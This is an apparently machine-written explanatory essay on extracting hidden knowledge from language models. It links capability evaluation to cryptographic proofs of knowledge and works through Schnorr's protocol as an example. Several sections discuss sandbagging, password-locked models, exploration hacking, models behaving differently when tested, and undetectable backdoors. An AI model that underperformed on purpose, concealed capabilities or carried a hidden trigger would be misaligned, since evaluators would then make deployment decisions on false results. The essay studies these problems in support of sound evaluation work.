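# Fine-tuning, Probing and Prompting as Ways to Extract Hidden Knowledge from Language Models

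## Background: why a low score is ambiguous

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer text with text. Rewording the question (prompting), training the model further (fine-tuning) or inspecting the numbers inside it (probing) sometimes reveals a skill or fact missing from its ordinary answers. These are the main kinds of extractor, a term from cryptography used here for any procedure that uses access to a model to obtain knowledge or performance the model does not show by default.

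An extractor is useful because a low score can have several causes. Suppose a model scores 30% on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and an evaluator must decide whether it could do better. Guessing would give 25 right answers on average, and any score from about 17 to 33 would be unsurprising, so the model may know nothing about the subject. It may also know 80 of the answers, get 55 of those wrong on purpose and guess the remaining 20. Or it may know most of the answers but write them in a form that the marking software cannot read.

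*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to language models a forced-choice test that clinicians use to detect faked memory loss. A patient who truly cannot remember scores at chance, while one who scores well below chance must know the right answers in order to avoid them. Similarly, a model that knew 80 of the 100 answers and avoided them all would get about 5 right, low enough for the evaluator to catch it. But the test only catches crude faking. When told to underperform, the small models in that experiment favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, and a model that always picks option B scores about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread. So the total score alone rarely shows whether a model lacks the knowledge or is hiding it, and the evaluator has to do something further to the model.

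### Weights, activations, prompts and the four ways in

A model consists of layers of simple computing units. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Activations are the numbers that the units produce while the model processes a text, and they differ with every input. The prompt is the input text, which includes the question and any instructions, examples or earlier conversation.

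A low score is ambiguous because a model's answers depend on both its weights and the prompt. The evaluator wants to know about the weights, but sees their effects only through the prompts she happened to try.

Prompting extracts knowledge by changing the model's input without changing its weights. The evaluator might ask the model to work step by step, or put a few solved problems before the real one. She only needs to send text and read the reply, which any customer of the model can do.

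Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired output, called demonstrations when they are worked examples of the task. Each example shifts the weights slightly, making similar outputs more likely. The evaluator needs either the weights or a service that will fine-tune the model for her, and someone who can produce good examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach for recovering deliberately hidden capabilities.

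Reward-based training, also called reinforcement learning, doesn't use the examples. The model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires the same access to the weights, plus a reliable way to score answers. It stalls if the model never produces a good answer, because then there is nothing to reward.

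Probing leaves the model unchanged. A researcher runs the model on many inputs whose correct labels she knows, such as true and false statements, and records the activations. She then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The probe is often just a weighted sum of them. This method requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which the public interface of a commercial model does not normally provide. The probe's predictions also don't show whether the model ever uses the same information.

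### Reasons for a score below ability

The most common cause is probably a prompt or set-up that does not suit the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that accuracy on maths problems can drop significantly when the question includes irrelevant information. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar aids improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that differences in set-up mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain tasks involving long chains of actions. It concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a test configuration unless it explains how the tester drew those capabilities out. That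 seems right, and it applies to the 30% as well.

Developers train models to refuse requests that look dangerous, and a refusal earns no marks, so a model can score zero on questions it could answer. Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, recorded a score of 0.0 on a free-response biology test because the model refused to answer. They then trained it further, rewarding compliance and adding biology problems and practice with a web browser, and it passed the human expert baseline on the same test.

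A model may also do badly because it is imitating poor text. In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to continue text of every kind, including text by people who are mistaken, so a context that suggests a weak answer can produce one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Imitation is a plausible explanation, though later training to please human raters could produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, the user's introduction did not change the weights, so the model still had the knowledge behind its better answers.

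Unlearning is further training meant to delete dangerous or private knowledge from a finished model. The model may stop producing the knowledge while much of it stays in the weights. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five common methods on models whose accuracy on the forgotten facts had fallen to 0%. The researchers fine-tuned these models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and asked about the rest. A substantial part of the missing knowledge came back. In most of the models, some returned even after training on 1,000 examples from a general instruction dataset. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out the natural comparison, which is a model retrained without the material. Unrelated data should not restore the material in that model, because it never learned it.

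### Sandbagging and model organisms

The last cause, sandbagging, worries safety researchers most. Van der Weij and colleagues define it as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. Unlike the other causes, it produces a low score that serves a purpose, such as avoiding restrictions that a high score would bring. The purpose may be the model's or the developer's. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a company that hides its model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

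*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) uses "sandbagging" more broadly, for any case in which a model conceals its true capabilities. It lists accidental causes, including shallow unlearning and training against refusals that only replaces open refusals with quietly bad answers. Under the strategic definition, neither case would count unless the bad answers served a goal. An evaluator cannot tell from a score of 30% whether the concealment is strategic or accidental, and may not need to know when deciding whether to release the model.

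There is little evidence either way on how often models sandbag of their own accord. Taylor and colleagues cite work showing that leading models can recognise when they are being tested, behave differently when they do, and imitate less capable systems. In other experiments, models strategically underperformed without being told to, though in contrived scenarios. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the models' use inside the company found no sandbagging. It also rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which makes the monitoring result somewhat weaker evidence that the models don't sandbag.

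Natural cases are rare, and researchers have no independent way to learn what the model in such a case could do, so they build their own. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour, so that researchers know the truth when they test a method on it. For sandbagging, the usual model organism is the password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a password. Another approach takes less work: it gives an ordinary model a motive and an instruction to underperform, and leaves its weights unchanged.

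With model organisms, researchers can measure what share of a hidden ability an extractor recovered, which they can't do with an ordinary model. But the hiding is artificial, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a locked ability may be easier to bring out than one that a model withholds because of goals it acquired in training.

### What rests on the answer

Underperformance matters more in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, than in ordinary use, because a low score on these tests is reassuring. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes developers deploying a model on the grounds that tests show it cannot do something dangerous. But tests that vary only the prompt give a lower bound on what the model can do, and the safety argument needs an upper bound.

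Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how such results affect deployment decisions. It sets capability thresholds, describes the protections the company plans to apply at each, and commits the company to regular reports explaining why it chose to deploy given the risks. One threshold is the ability to replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this threshold, and it released Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, to the public with its predecessor's biological protections. Above the threshold, the policy calls for protections over a wider set of uses. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that if a test misses such a capability, the model may be released without the safeguards, monitoring and access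 limits it needs.

Developers try to guard against misleadingly low scores. Anthropic, for example, keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, for some tests. This deals with refusal, but a badly chosen prompt would still mislead the evaluator, and sandbagging might too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice on AI must use extraction methods at least as good as the state of the art, which may include fine-tuning, and must match what likely misusers could achieve.

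The stakes are higher still when a company publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall them and anyone can train them further. For that reason, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) relies on tests of versions that the company fine-tuned for harm. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach what the company calls High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and the company released the weights.

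That conclusion is itself an inference from failure. OpenAI's staff tried hard to raise the scores but could not get them above a threshold, and they inferred that others could not either. They had some of the best training tools in the world, so their inference is stronger than one from a handful of prompts, but it is still open to doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that because results depend on the prompts and test examples used, it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. This raises the questions of what a failed extraction shows about a model and how much an evaluator must try before concluding that an ability is absent.

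A successful extraction is also ambiguous, because the extractor may have supplied the capability. An evaluator could raise the score from 30% to 100% by pasting the answer key into the prompt, but nobody would credit the model with that result. A short instruction to think carefully is at the opposite extreme, and fine-tuning on thousands of solved problems is somewhere in between. It is therefore unclear how much an extractor can contribute before its success reflects the extractor more than the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes between surfacing a latent capability, usually called elicitation, and imparting a new one, usually called teaching.

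Refusals and a lack of ability often both contribute to a low score. Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise in gpt-oss's biology scores partly to the end of refusals and partly to new ability in biology. The split hardly mattered for the decision to publish the weights, because the researchers assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train any missing ability into the model. It would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether the original model had knowledge that its answers didn't show.

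## Proofs of knowledge: knowing as what an extractor can compute

Whether the original gpt-oss had biological knowledge that its answers didn't show depends partly on what it means for a machine to know something. Cryptographers had to answer a version of this question in the 1980s, when they were designing protocols in which one computer convinces another that it holds a secret without revealing it. They couldn't prove such a protocol secure until they had defined "knows". Roughly, they said that a machine knows something if a second program, the extractor, can compute it in a reasonable time with the machine's help.

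### Proving a statement and proving knowledge

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced interactive proofs, in which two programs exchange messages about a statement that both can see. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept the statement. The verifier, which has limited computing time and can make random choices, asks questions and then accepts or rejects. The journal version (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) sets two conditions. If the statement is true, the verifier accepts with probability close to 1. If it is false, the verifier accepts with only a tiny probability, no matter which prover it faces.

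Both conditions concern the truth of the statement. Often the simplest way to prove it is to provide a witness, which is evidence that anyone can check quickly. If the statement is that a road network allows a round trip through every town exactly once, the route itself is a witness. But a verifier that receives the route learns much more than whether one exists. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked how much a prover must reveal, and found proofs that convey nothing beyond the truth of the statement, which they called zero-knowledge. The verifier in such a proof could have produced a convincing copy of the conversation by itself. The three compare the verifier to a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If he could type out the same conversation at home, the call would tell him nothing new.

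This makes knowledge relative to computing power. In a logical sense, anyone who has the number 8,633 also has its prime factors, 89 and 97, because they follow from it. But no existing computer can factor a suitably chosen thousand-digit number, so a message that contains its factors conveys knowledge.

In an aside, the 1985 paper describes a machine that picks two large primes, multiplies them, erases them and outputs the product, and considers whether the machine knows the factors. One possible test is whether the factors appeared in its memory at some point. Another is whether an observer who watched every step could work them out. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that even the second test might be too narrow. They informally proposed that the machine knows the factors if an observer with bounded computing time, who may run it several times and alter the contents of its tapes between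 runs, can use it to compute them.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (Feige, Fiat and Shamir, 1988) distinguished proofs of knowledge from proofs that a statement is true. Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factorisation, so a proof that one exists gives the verifier no new information, but a proof that the prover knows the factorisation can serve as an identity check. Similarly, every exam question has a right answer, and the examiner wants to find out whether the candidate knows it.

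One of their examples shows why such a proof can convince. Suppose a prover claims to know the factors of 21, which stands in for a far larger number. As evidence, it offers to take square roots modulo 21, where only the remainder after division by 21 counts. If the prover picks the numbers, its answers are no evidence, since it could have started from the roots and squared them. If the verifier picks them at random, the answers are good evidence, even though the verifier can't find the factors from them. A slightly different verifier could find the factors by choosing 2, squaring it and sending 4, whose roots modulo 21 are 2, 5, 16 and 19. If the prover replies with 5, then 5 − 2 = 3 is a factor of 21. The prover sees only the 4 and can't tell the two verifiers apart, so if it can answer the first, it would also reveal the factors to the second.

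It took several attempts to turn this into a definition. Feige and colleagues settled on requiring a single extractor that succeeds with every prover that convinces the verifier with more than negligible probability. The extractor may reset the prover and run it again, but it doesn't need to inspect or modify it. They had considered a broader rule, under which a prover knows a witness if some program with complete control over the prover can print it. Under that rule, the prover need not be "aware" of the witness, which may sit in a part of its code that it never reaches or emerge only from a complicated combination of many runs. A prover could then know the witness in a way that the verifier couldn't detect.

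*On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) identified a gap in the earlier definitions. A prover's success rate can be substantial on some problems and tiny on others, however large the problems become. Such a rate is neither negligible nor, in the technical sense, non-negligible, and the earlier definitions required nothing in that case. This mattered when designers used a proof of knowledge inside a larger protocol. Bellare and Goldreich replaced the cut-off with a rule that gives the extractor more time when the prover succeeds less often.

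### The definition

Their definition starts from a relation that fixes which witnesses count for which statements. A statement x may have one witness, several or none. The verifier has knowledge error κ, a number between 0 and 1, if it meets two conditions. Some prover must be able to convince it every time when a witness exists, which rules out a verifier that rejects everybody. There must also be an extractor that works as follows for every prover and every statement that has a witness. If the prover convinces the verifier with a probability p greater than κ, the extractor outputs a witness, and the expected number of steps it takes is at most

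|x|ᶜ / (p − κ)

where |x| is the length of the statement and c is a constant.

The numerator is polynomial in the length of the statement. The denominator shrinks as the prover's success rate falls toward κ, which raises the limit on the extractor's work. If κ is 1/2, the limit is 2 times the numerator for a prover that always succeeds, 4 times for one that succeeds 75% of the time, and 100 times for one that succeeds 51% of the time. The limit applies to the average over the extractor's and the prover's random choices, so a single run may take longer.

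The knowledge error is the chance that the verifier accepts although the prover has no witness. Bellare and Goldreich illustrate it with two networks that are identical except for the labels on their points. The prover claims to know a relabelling that turns one into the other. It shuffles the labels of the first network and sends the result. The verifier then picks one of the two original networks at random and asks how to relabel it to get the shuffled one. A prover that doesn't know the relabelling between the originals can still answer for the first network, since it did the shuffling, so it passes half the time. To pass more often, it must sometimes be able to answer both questions about the same shuffled network, and together those answers give the relabelling. The knowledge error of one round is therefore 1/2, and twenty rounds in sequence reduce it to about one in a million.

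The extractor has no access to the prover's private inputs or coin flips. It can submit any partial conversation and receive the prover's reply. Each reply counts as one step, however much computation the prover used to produce it, so the definition can also cover provers far more powerful than the extractor.

The same extractor must work for all provers and all statements. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because for any single statement there is a program that prints the witness, and it would "extract" the witness even from a prover that knew nothing. Similarly, a prompt that contains the answers can elicit them from a language model that didn't know them.

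Cryptographers later adjusted the details of the definition. Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* replaced the limit on the extractor's average running time with a strict limit. *More on Proofs of Knowledge* (Halevi and Micali, 1998) added the requirement that the prover's effort in giving the proof be comparable to its effort during an extraction.

### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

Schnorr's *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards* introduces a protocol that lets a card identify itself, and its extractor is simple enough to work through by hand. Real versions use enormous numbers, but in this example all multiplication is modulo 23. Because 2¹¹ = 2,048 = 89 × 23 + 1, the powers of 2 repeat after 11 different values, so their exponents matter only modulo 11.

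The prover's secret is 7. Its public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. Everyone can see the public key and knows that some exponent produces it, so the prover only has to show that it has that exponent.

The prover picks a random number k, here 3, and sends the commitment 2³ = 8. The verifier sends back a random challenge from 0 to 10, here 2. The prover multiplies the challenge by its secret, 7, adds k and reduces modulo 11. This gives 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which leaves 6, so its answer is 6. The verifier can check this answer without knowing k or the secret. It computes 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18, and compares this with the commitment times the public key raised to the power of the challenge. That is 8 × 13² = 1,352, which also leaves 18, so the verifier accepts.

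The extractor goes through the same steps and then rewinds the prover, which means returning it to its state just after it sent the 8. This time it sends the challenge 5. The prover is still committed to k = 3 and answers 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which leaves 5. (This passes the check too: both sides come to 9.) The extractor now has two equations modulo 11:

6 = k + 2 × secret

5 = k + 5 × secret

Subtracting one from the other removes k, so the secret is (6 − 5)/(2 − 5), or 1 divided by −3. Modulo 11, −3 is the same as 8, and 8 × 7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1, so the secret is 7.

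The calculation works for any prover that passes the check on both challenges, however it computed its answers. A prover without the secret can prepare for only one challenge. It might guess that the challenge will be 4, choose 1 as its answer and work backwards to the commitment that passes the check, which is 18. If the challenge is 4, it passes; otherwise it has no answer. The knowledge error in this small version is therefore 1/11. For protocols in which two answers to the same commitment reveal the witness, Ciampi's lecture slides give the extractor's expected time as 1/(p − κ), which is the earlier bound without its polynomial factor.

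During a real login, the verifier can't rewind the prover. It gets one answer per commitment, and the prover picks a new k each time. To find the secret from the answer 6 alone, the verifier would first have to recover k from the commitment 8, which with large numbers is as hard as recovering the secret from the public key. A verifier that could rewind would be able to compute the secret and then impersonate the prover. The extractor takes no part in the login. It is part of a mathematical argument about what can be computed using the prover's program, where the program can be run twice from the same state. Because the extractor can rewind the prover and the verifier can't, a proof can show that the prover knows the secret without revealing it to the verifier.

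### Applying the idea to language models

An evaluator testing a language model is closer to the extractor's position than to the verifier's. Bellare and Goldreich treat a prover as a function that takes an input and the conversation so far and returns a probability distribution over the next message. A language model with fixed weights is almost exactly such a function. The evaluator can replay a conversation up to any point, vary what comes next and compare the replies, as often as her budget allows. She has less freedom if a service hides the model's intermediate reasoning or doesn't let her edit its earlier replies.

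The rest of the definition transfers less well. It applies only when p, the probability that the prover convinces the verifier, exceeds the knowledge error. If a prover has the secret but stays silent or deliberately answers wrongly, p is 0 and the definition guarantees nothing. Bellare and Goldreich intended this limit, because they wanted to capture the knowledge "demonstrated by the interaction", not everything the prover knows. A sandbagging model is uncooperative in the same way. The looser idea of 1985, that a machine knows whatever a bounded procedure can use it to compute, therefore suits hidden knowledge better. By that standard, a model that knows 80 answers and deliberately gets 55 of them wrong does know all 80, provided that some bounded extractor can recover them, though no theorem identifies which extractor will work.

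Cryptographic witnesses are also easy to check. Anyone can multiply two factors or raise 2 to the power of 7. Some of what language models know is just as easy to check, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests or a proof that software can verify. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model expects a new compound to be toxic may have nothing to check the extractor's output against.

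The evaluator usually gets around this by asking questions she already has the answers to. The guessing rate then serves as the knowledge error, which is 1/4 for one question with four options and just under one in a million for answering ten such questions correctly in a row. In Schnorr's protocol, however, the verifier can check the prover's answers without having the secret. An evaluator without an answer key may be unable to tell whether the extraction worked, but if she uses one, she may leak the answers to the extractor.

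Rewinding leaves the prover unchanged, but fine-tuning alters the model. Training examples may also contain the knowledge the evaluator is looking for, while the challenges 2 and 5 are random numbers that carry no information about the secret. Even the permissive 1985 version, which let the observer alter the machine's tapes, fits prompting better than fine-tuning, because the tapes hold the machine's input, random bits and working memory. A language model's prompt corresponds roughly to a tape, and its weights to the program.

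*On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2016) describes later cryptographic techniques that depend on the prover's actual program, not just its replies. One could count fine-tuning among these, since it takes the model's weights as input and computes an answer from them. That seems a fair extension, but anyone who makes it then has to measure how much of the answer came from the fine-tuning examples.

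An extractor that doesn't change the model may still find the answer without using the model's knowledge. Bellare and Goldreich's definition doesn't require it to consult the prover. In the small version of Schnorr's protocol, it could try the exponents from 0 to 10 and find the 7, and it would "extract" the secret just as well from a prover that sent nonsense. Extraction is evidence about the prover only when the extractor couldn't have found the witness alone. Cryptographers ensure this by assuming that the underlying problem is hard. An evaluator with a set of chemistry questions can't rely on that assumption, so she has to test whether the extractor could answer them alone, for example by applying it to a model that lacks the knowledge. If it does equally well there, its success isn't evidence that the original model has the knowledge.

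Another difference is that "polynomial time" describes how work grows as problems get longer, so it has no meaning for one model and one question. The evaluator has to name a budget instead, in queries, training examples or money. Whether a model knows something may then depend on the budget. Wallace and colleagues' attacker, with millions of dollars for computing, could extract things that a customer with a few prompts could not. Knowledge in the 1985 paper is likewise relative to specified computing resources.

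### Limits in principle

Several results in cryptography show that, if certain widely used assumptions hold, there can be no general guarantee that an evaluator can extract everything a model contains. This is true even if she has the weights, can query the model freely and may run any efficient algorithm.

Bitansky and colleagues studied one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Such a function is extractable if, for any program that produces one of its outputs, an extractor can find an input that leads to that output. In this sense, the program must know such an input. The extractor may depend on the program's code, and it is given all the information that the program receives. They proved that if indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no one-way function is extractable from every program. Such an obfuscator scrambles programs so that no efficient procedure can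 tell which of two programs with the same size and behaviour a scrambled version came from.

The result holds when the program may receive extra information of any polynomial length. When that length has a fixed bound, the researchers could build extractable one-way functions. They assumed that one-way functions exist and that there are schemes that let anyone verify someone else's computation.

It is unclear whether a program knows an input that no efficient extractor can recover from it. Under the cryptographic definition, it doesn't. Yet the program may have used that input to compute its output, and many people would say that it must therefore have had it. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "know". For someone judging whether a system is dangerous, it matters more that a program can use information that no efficient inspection would recover.

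Backdoors raise the same problem in a setting closer to machine learning. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger, and a password-locked model is a harmless example. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody limited to queries can efficiently find any input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes secure digital signatures. These backdoors can also survive further training by gradient descent, the method behind fine-tuning, so an evaluator can't rely on a little extra training to remove them.

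They also proved a stronger result for two training methods, both much simpler than those used for language models. With these methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the complete network and its training data. The proof for one method assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, and the proof for the other assumes the same of Sparse PCA, which they link to the problem of finding a planted clique in a random graph.

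*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task than searching for the trigger. The defender only has to judge whether a particular input is the trigger. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a function, a trigger is selected at random, and the attacker then alters the function so that it gives a different output on the trigger and almost the same outputs everywhere else. The defender receives an input and a full description of a function, either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which pair it received.

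With unlimited computing time, the defender can win reliably if the alteration affects a small enough share of inputs for the kind of function involved. An efficient defence also exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do appreciably better than a coin toss against the class of all functions computable by polynomial-size circuits, even though the function's description contains evidence of the alteration.

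All these results are conditional. Christiano and colleagues note that Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an indistinguishability obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions, so the condition isn't far-fetched. If someone refuted one of those assumptions, the proof that depends on it would no longer apply, but that alone wouldn't provide a working extractor. The results also show only that some functions resist inspection, not that trained language models are among them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the function in their proof, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense.

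They add that people who examine a real model may have more information than the defender in the game, such as the training data and a record of the whole training process. In their proof, a defender who had the key that the attacker used to build the altered function could easily find the trigger. An auditor inside the company that trained a model may therefore find things that an outsider with only the weights cannot.

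## Having a capability, showing it and lacking it

People who test language models mostly say that a model has or lacks a capability, rather than use the cryptographers' vocabulary. They usually leave both phrases undefined. Greenblatt and colleagues knew of no rigorous definition, so they wrote an informal one for their work on password-locked models.

Under their definition, a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a set of inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. If such a prompt exists but a developer or auditor doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that person. For example, a password-locked model that exhibits good coding skill only when given the password still possesses that skill without it, but the skill is hidden from anyone who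 doesn't have the password.

### Reasonable prompts

Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single French words into English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, while one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but to show that the model lacks it, she would have to rule out every such prompt. The capability might appear only when the prompt contains a password, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token passwords. A thousand failures with ordinary prompts are almost no evidence about whether one of those passwords would work. They are evidence that a customer is less likely to find the capability by accident, which is a weaker conclusion but often useful.

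Most of the difficulty is in defining "reasonable". Whether a prompt is reasonable has to depend on what it contributes, rather than on whether it is short or sounds natural. A gibberish password can leave all the translating to the model, while a single word can be the full answer to a test question. The contribution is a matter of degree, and five translated words probably just make the task clear. Whether a prompt is reasonable also depends partly on the test. A dictionary with half its entries missing supplies about half the answers if the evaluator tests the model on random words, but none if she tests it only on the missing ones.

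It is harder to say whether a model has a method than whether it has a fact. Suppose a model can multiply large numbers only when the prompt spells out long multiplication. The model works out the single-digit products and does the carrying, but it gets the method from the prompt. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, gives several scores instead of a yes-or-no verdict. "Natural capability" is the model's success rate on a task without help, and "intrinsic capability" is its success rate when it is given correct answers to the steps that the task depends on. The scores are more informative than a verdict, but somebody has to list the steps first.

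"Answers well" and "some prompt" can also be defined in different ways. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as able to solve a problem only if its chance of solving it passes a threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over a range of prompts instead of looking for the best one. A password-locked model would fail on that average because almost none of the prompts would contain the password. The paper has a separate category for such cases, latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the activations while the model runs) can bring out. It calls a capability absent if the model needs explicit training.

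### Nearby weights

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out capabilities that someone with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) include such capabilities in their definition in *Exploration Hacking*. They study models that deliberately avoid high-scoring answers during reward-based training, so that the training has nothing to reinforce. They need a definition of latent capability to distinguish such a model from one that can't produce the answers.

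Under their definition, a model has a latent capability if either it produces the target output with probability well above zero on some prompt similar in meaning to the original, or a model with nearby weights does so on the original prompts. "Nearby" means that the distance ‖θ − θ′‖ between the original weights θ and the altered weights θ′ is less than some number δ. In a footnote, they call these conditions possible heuristics and invite improvements.

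The similar-prompt condition covers a skill that the model shows only after a password or a lucky rewording. It misses a skill that no rewording brings out, such as unlearned knowledge that returns only with some fine-tuning, but the nearby-weights condition can cover that. If δ is small enough, the nearby-weights condition can also miss a skill that rewording brings out, because making the model show it under the original wording may take a weight change larger than δ.

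Neither condition works well as a general definition of capability. A model that picks at random from four options is right 25% of the time, which is well above zero. This isn't a problem for Jang and colleagues, because exploration hacking also requires that the model almost never produces the target output in training. A small change to the weights can also add knowledge. If fine-tuning on one new fact moves the weights only slightly, the original model was "near" a model with that knowledge but lacked it itself.

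### Competence and attempts

Psychologists face a similar problem with people and animals. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what a speaker knows (competence) from what she does with that knowledge (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The slip doesn't show that she can't conjugate "swim". Similarly, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface. Poor motor control may explain the dropping.

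The distinction can also strengthen the case that a capability is absent. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. An evaluator can similarly think of an obstacle that might hide a model's capability, remove it and test again.

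*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models, where it is hard to tell knowledge from the obstacles to showing it. A person's working memory is fairly separate from her grammar, but training a language model to refuse requests adjusts the same weights as teaching it chemistry.

Philosophers have long considered the view that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Some have adapted this view to machine learning, proposing that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is attempting the task. This doesn't assume that the model has intentions. If a model is attempting to translate a French word into English, its answer should change when the word changes and stay the same when only the wording of the request changes. A model instructed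 to answer "dog" to everything will get "chien" right, but it will also answer "dog" to "chat" (cat), so it isn't attempting to translate.

This conditional analysis handles refusals well, since they aren't attempts and so don't count against the model. It also suggests a test for the dictionary prompt, in which the evaluator changes the dictionary entry for "chien" to "cat". If the model then answers "cat", it was probably copying, though a model that knew French might also follow the altered dictionary.

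Faked attempts are harder to deal with because they can look like honest failures. A password-locked model imitates a weaker model, whose wrong answers vary with the question and may persist when the question is reworded. By the definition, the locked model still has the skill because it succeeds when given the password, but an evaluator without the password would record that it lacks the skill. Another hard case is a model trained so thoroughly to refuse that no prompt makes it try. It might succeed if it tried, yet many people would say that the training had removed the ability.

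### Socrates and the slave boy

In the *Meno*, which Plato probably wrote about 385 BC (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Socrates argues that what people call learning is recollection. To demonstrate this, he questions a slave boy who has never been taught geometry. In the translation published by MIT OpenCourseWare, he starts with a square that has two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks for the side length of a square with twice the area. The boy first says four feet, which would give an area of sixteen, then three, which would give nine, and then admits that he doesn't know.

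Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make a larger one and draws a diagonal across each. The diagonals enclose a tilted square made of four half-squares of two square feet each, so its area is eight square feet. The boy counts the halves, agrees that this is double the original area and identifies the diagonal as the tilted square's side.

Socrates insists that he taught the boy nothing and only asked questions, but he introduced the diagonal himself, and from then on the boy did little except count and agree. The boy could check the solution but couldn't find it. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, he didn't possess the ability to double a square, because the only questions that worked contained the construction. He did know some arithmetic and could reason well enough to follow the argument. The conditional analysis gives a similar result, since he clearly tried,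 and failed twice before Socrates supplied the answer.

The nearby-weights condition, applied loosely to a person, is more favorable to Socrates's view. A few minutes of conversation presumably changed the boy's brain only slightly, so he would count as having had the geometry already. But Socrates also thought that the boy's new opinions were still dreamlike and that repeated questioning in many forms would turn them into knowledge, which sounds a lot like training. If the boy could then double a square with three-foot sides, that would show he had the method by then, but not that he had it before he met Socrates.

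### A network with random weights

Before training, a language model's weights are random and its output is nonsense. No prompt that anyone could plausibly find would make it translate French, so in practice it lacks the skill under the reasonable-prompt definition. It also lacks the skill under the conditional analysis, because nothing it produces looks like an attempt. It presumably fails the nearby-weights condition too, since training probably moves the weights a long way.

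That isn't necessarily so in very wide networks. *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood of Any Sufficiently Wide Random Network* (2020) proves a theorem about idealised networks with a single output. As the network gets wider, it becomes almost certain that the optimal solution lies close to the random starting weights, and the distance between them shrinks towards zero.

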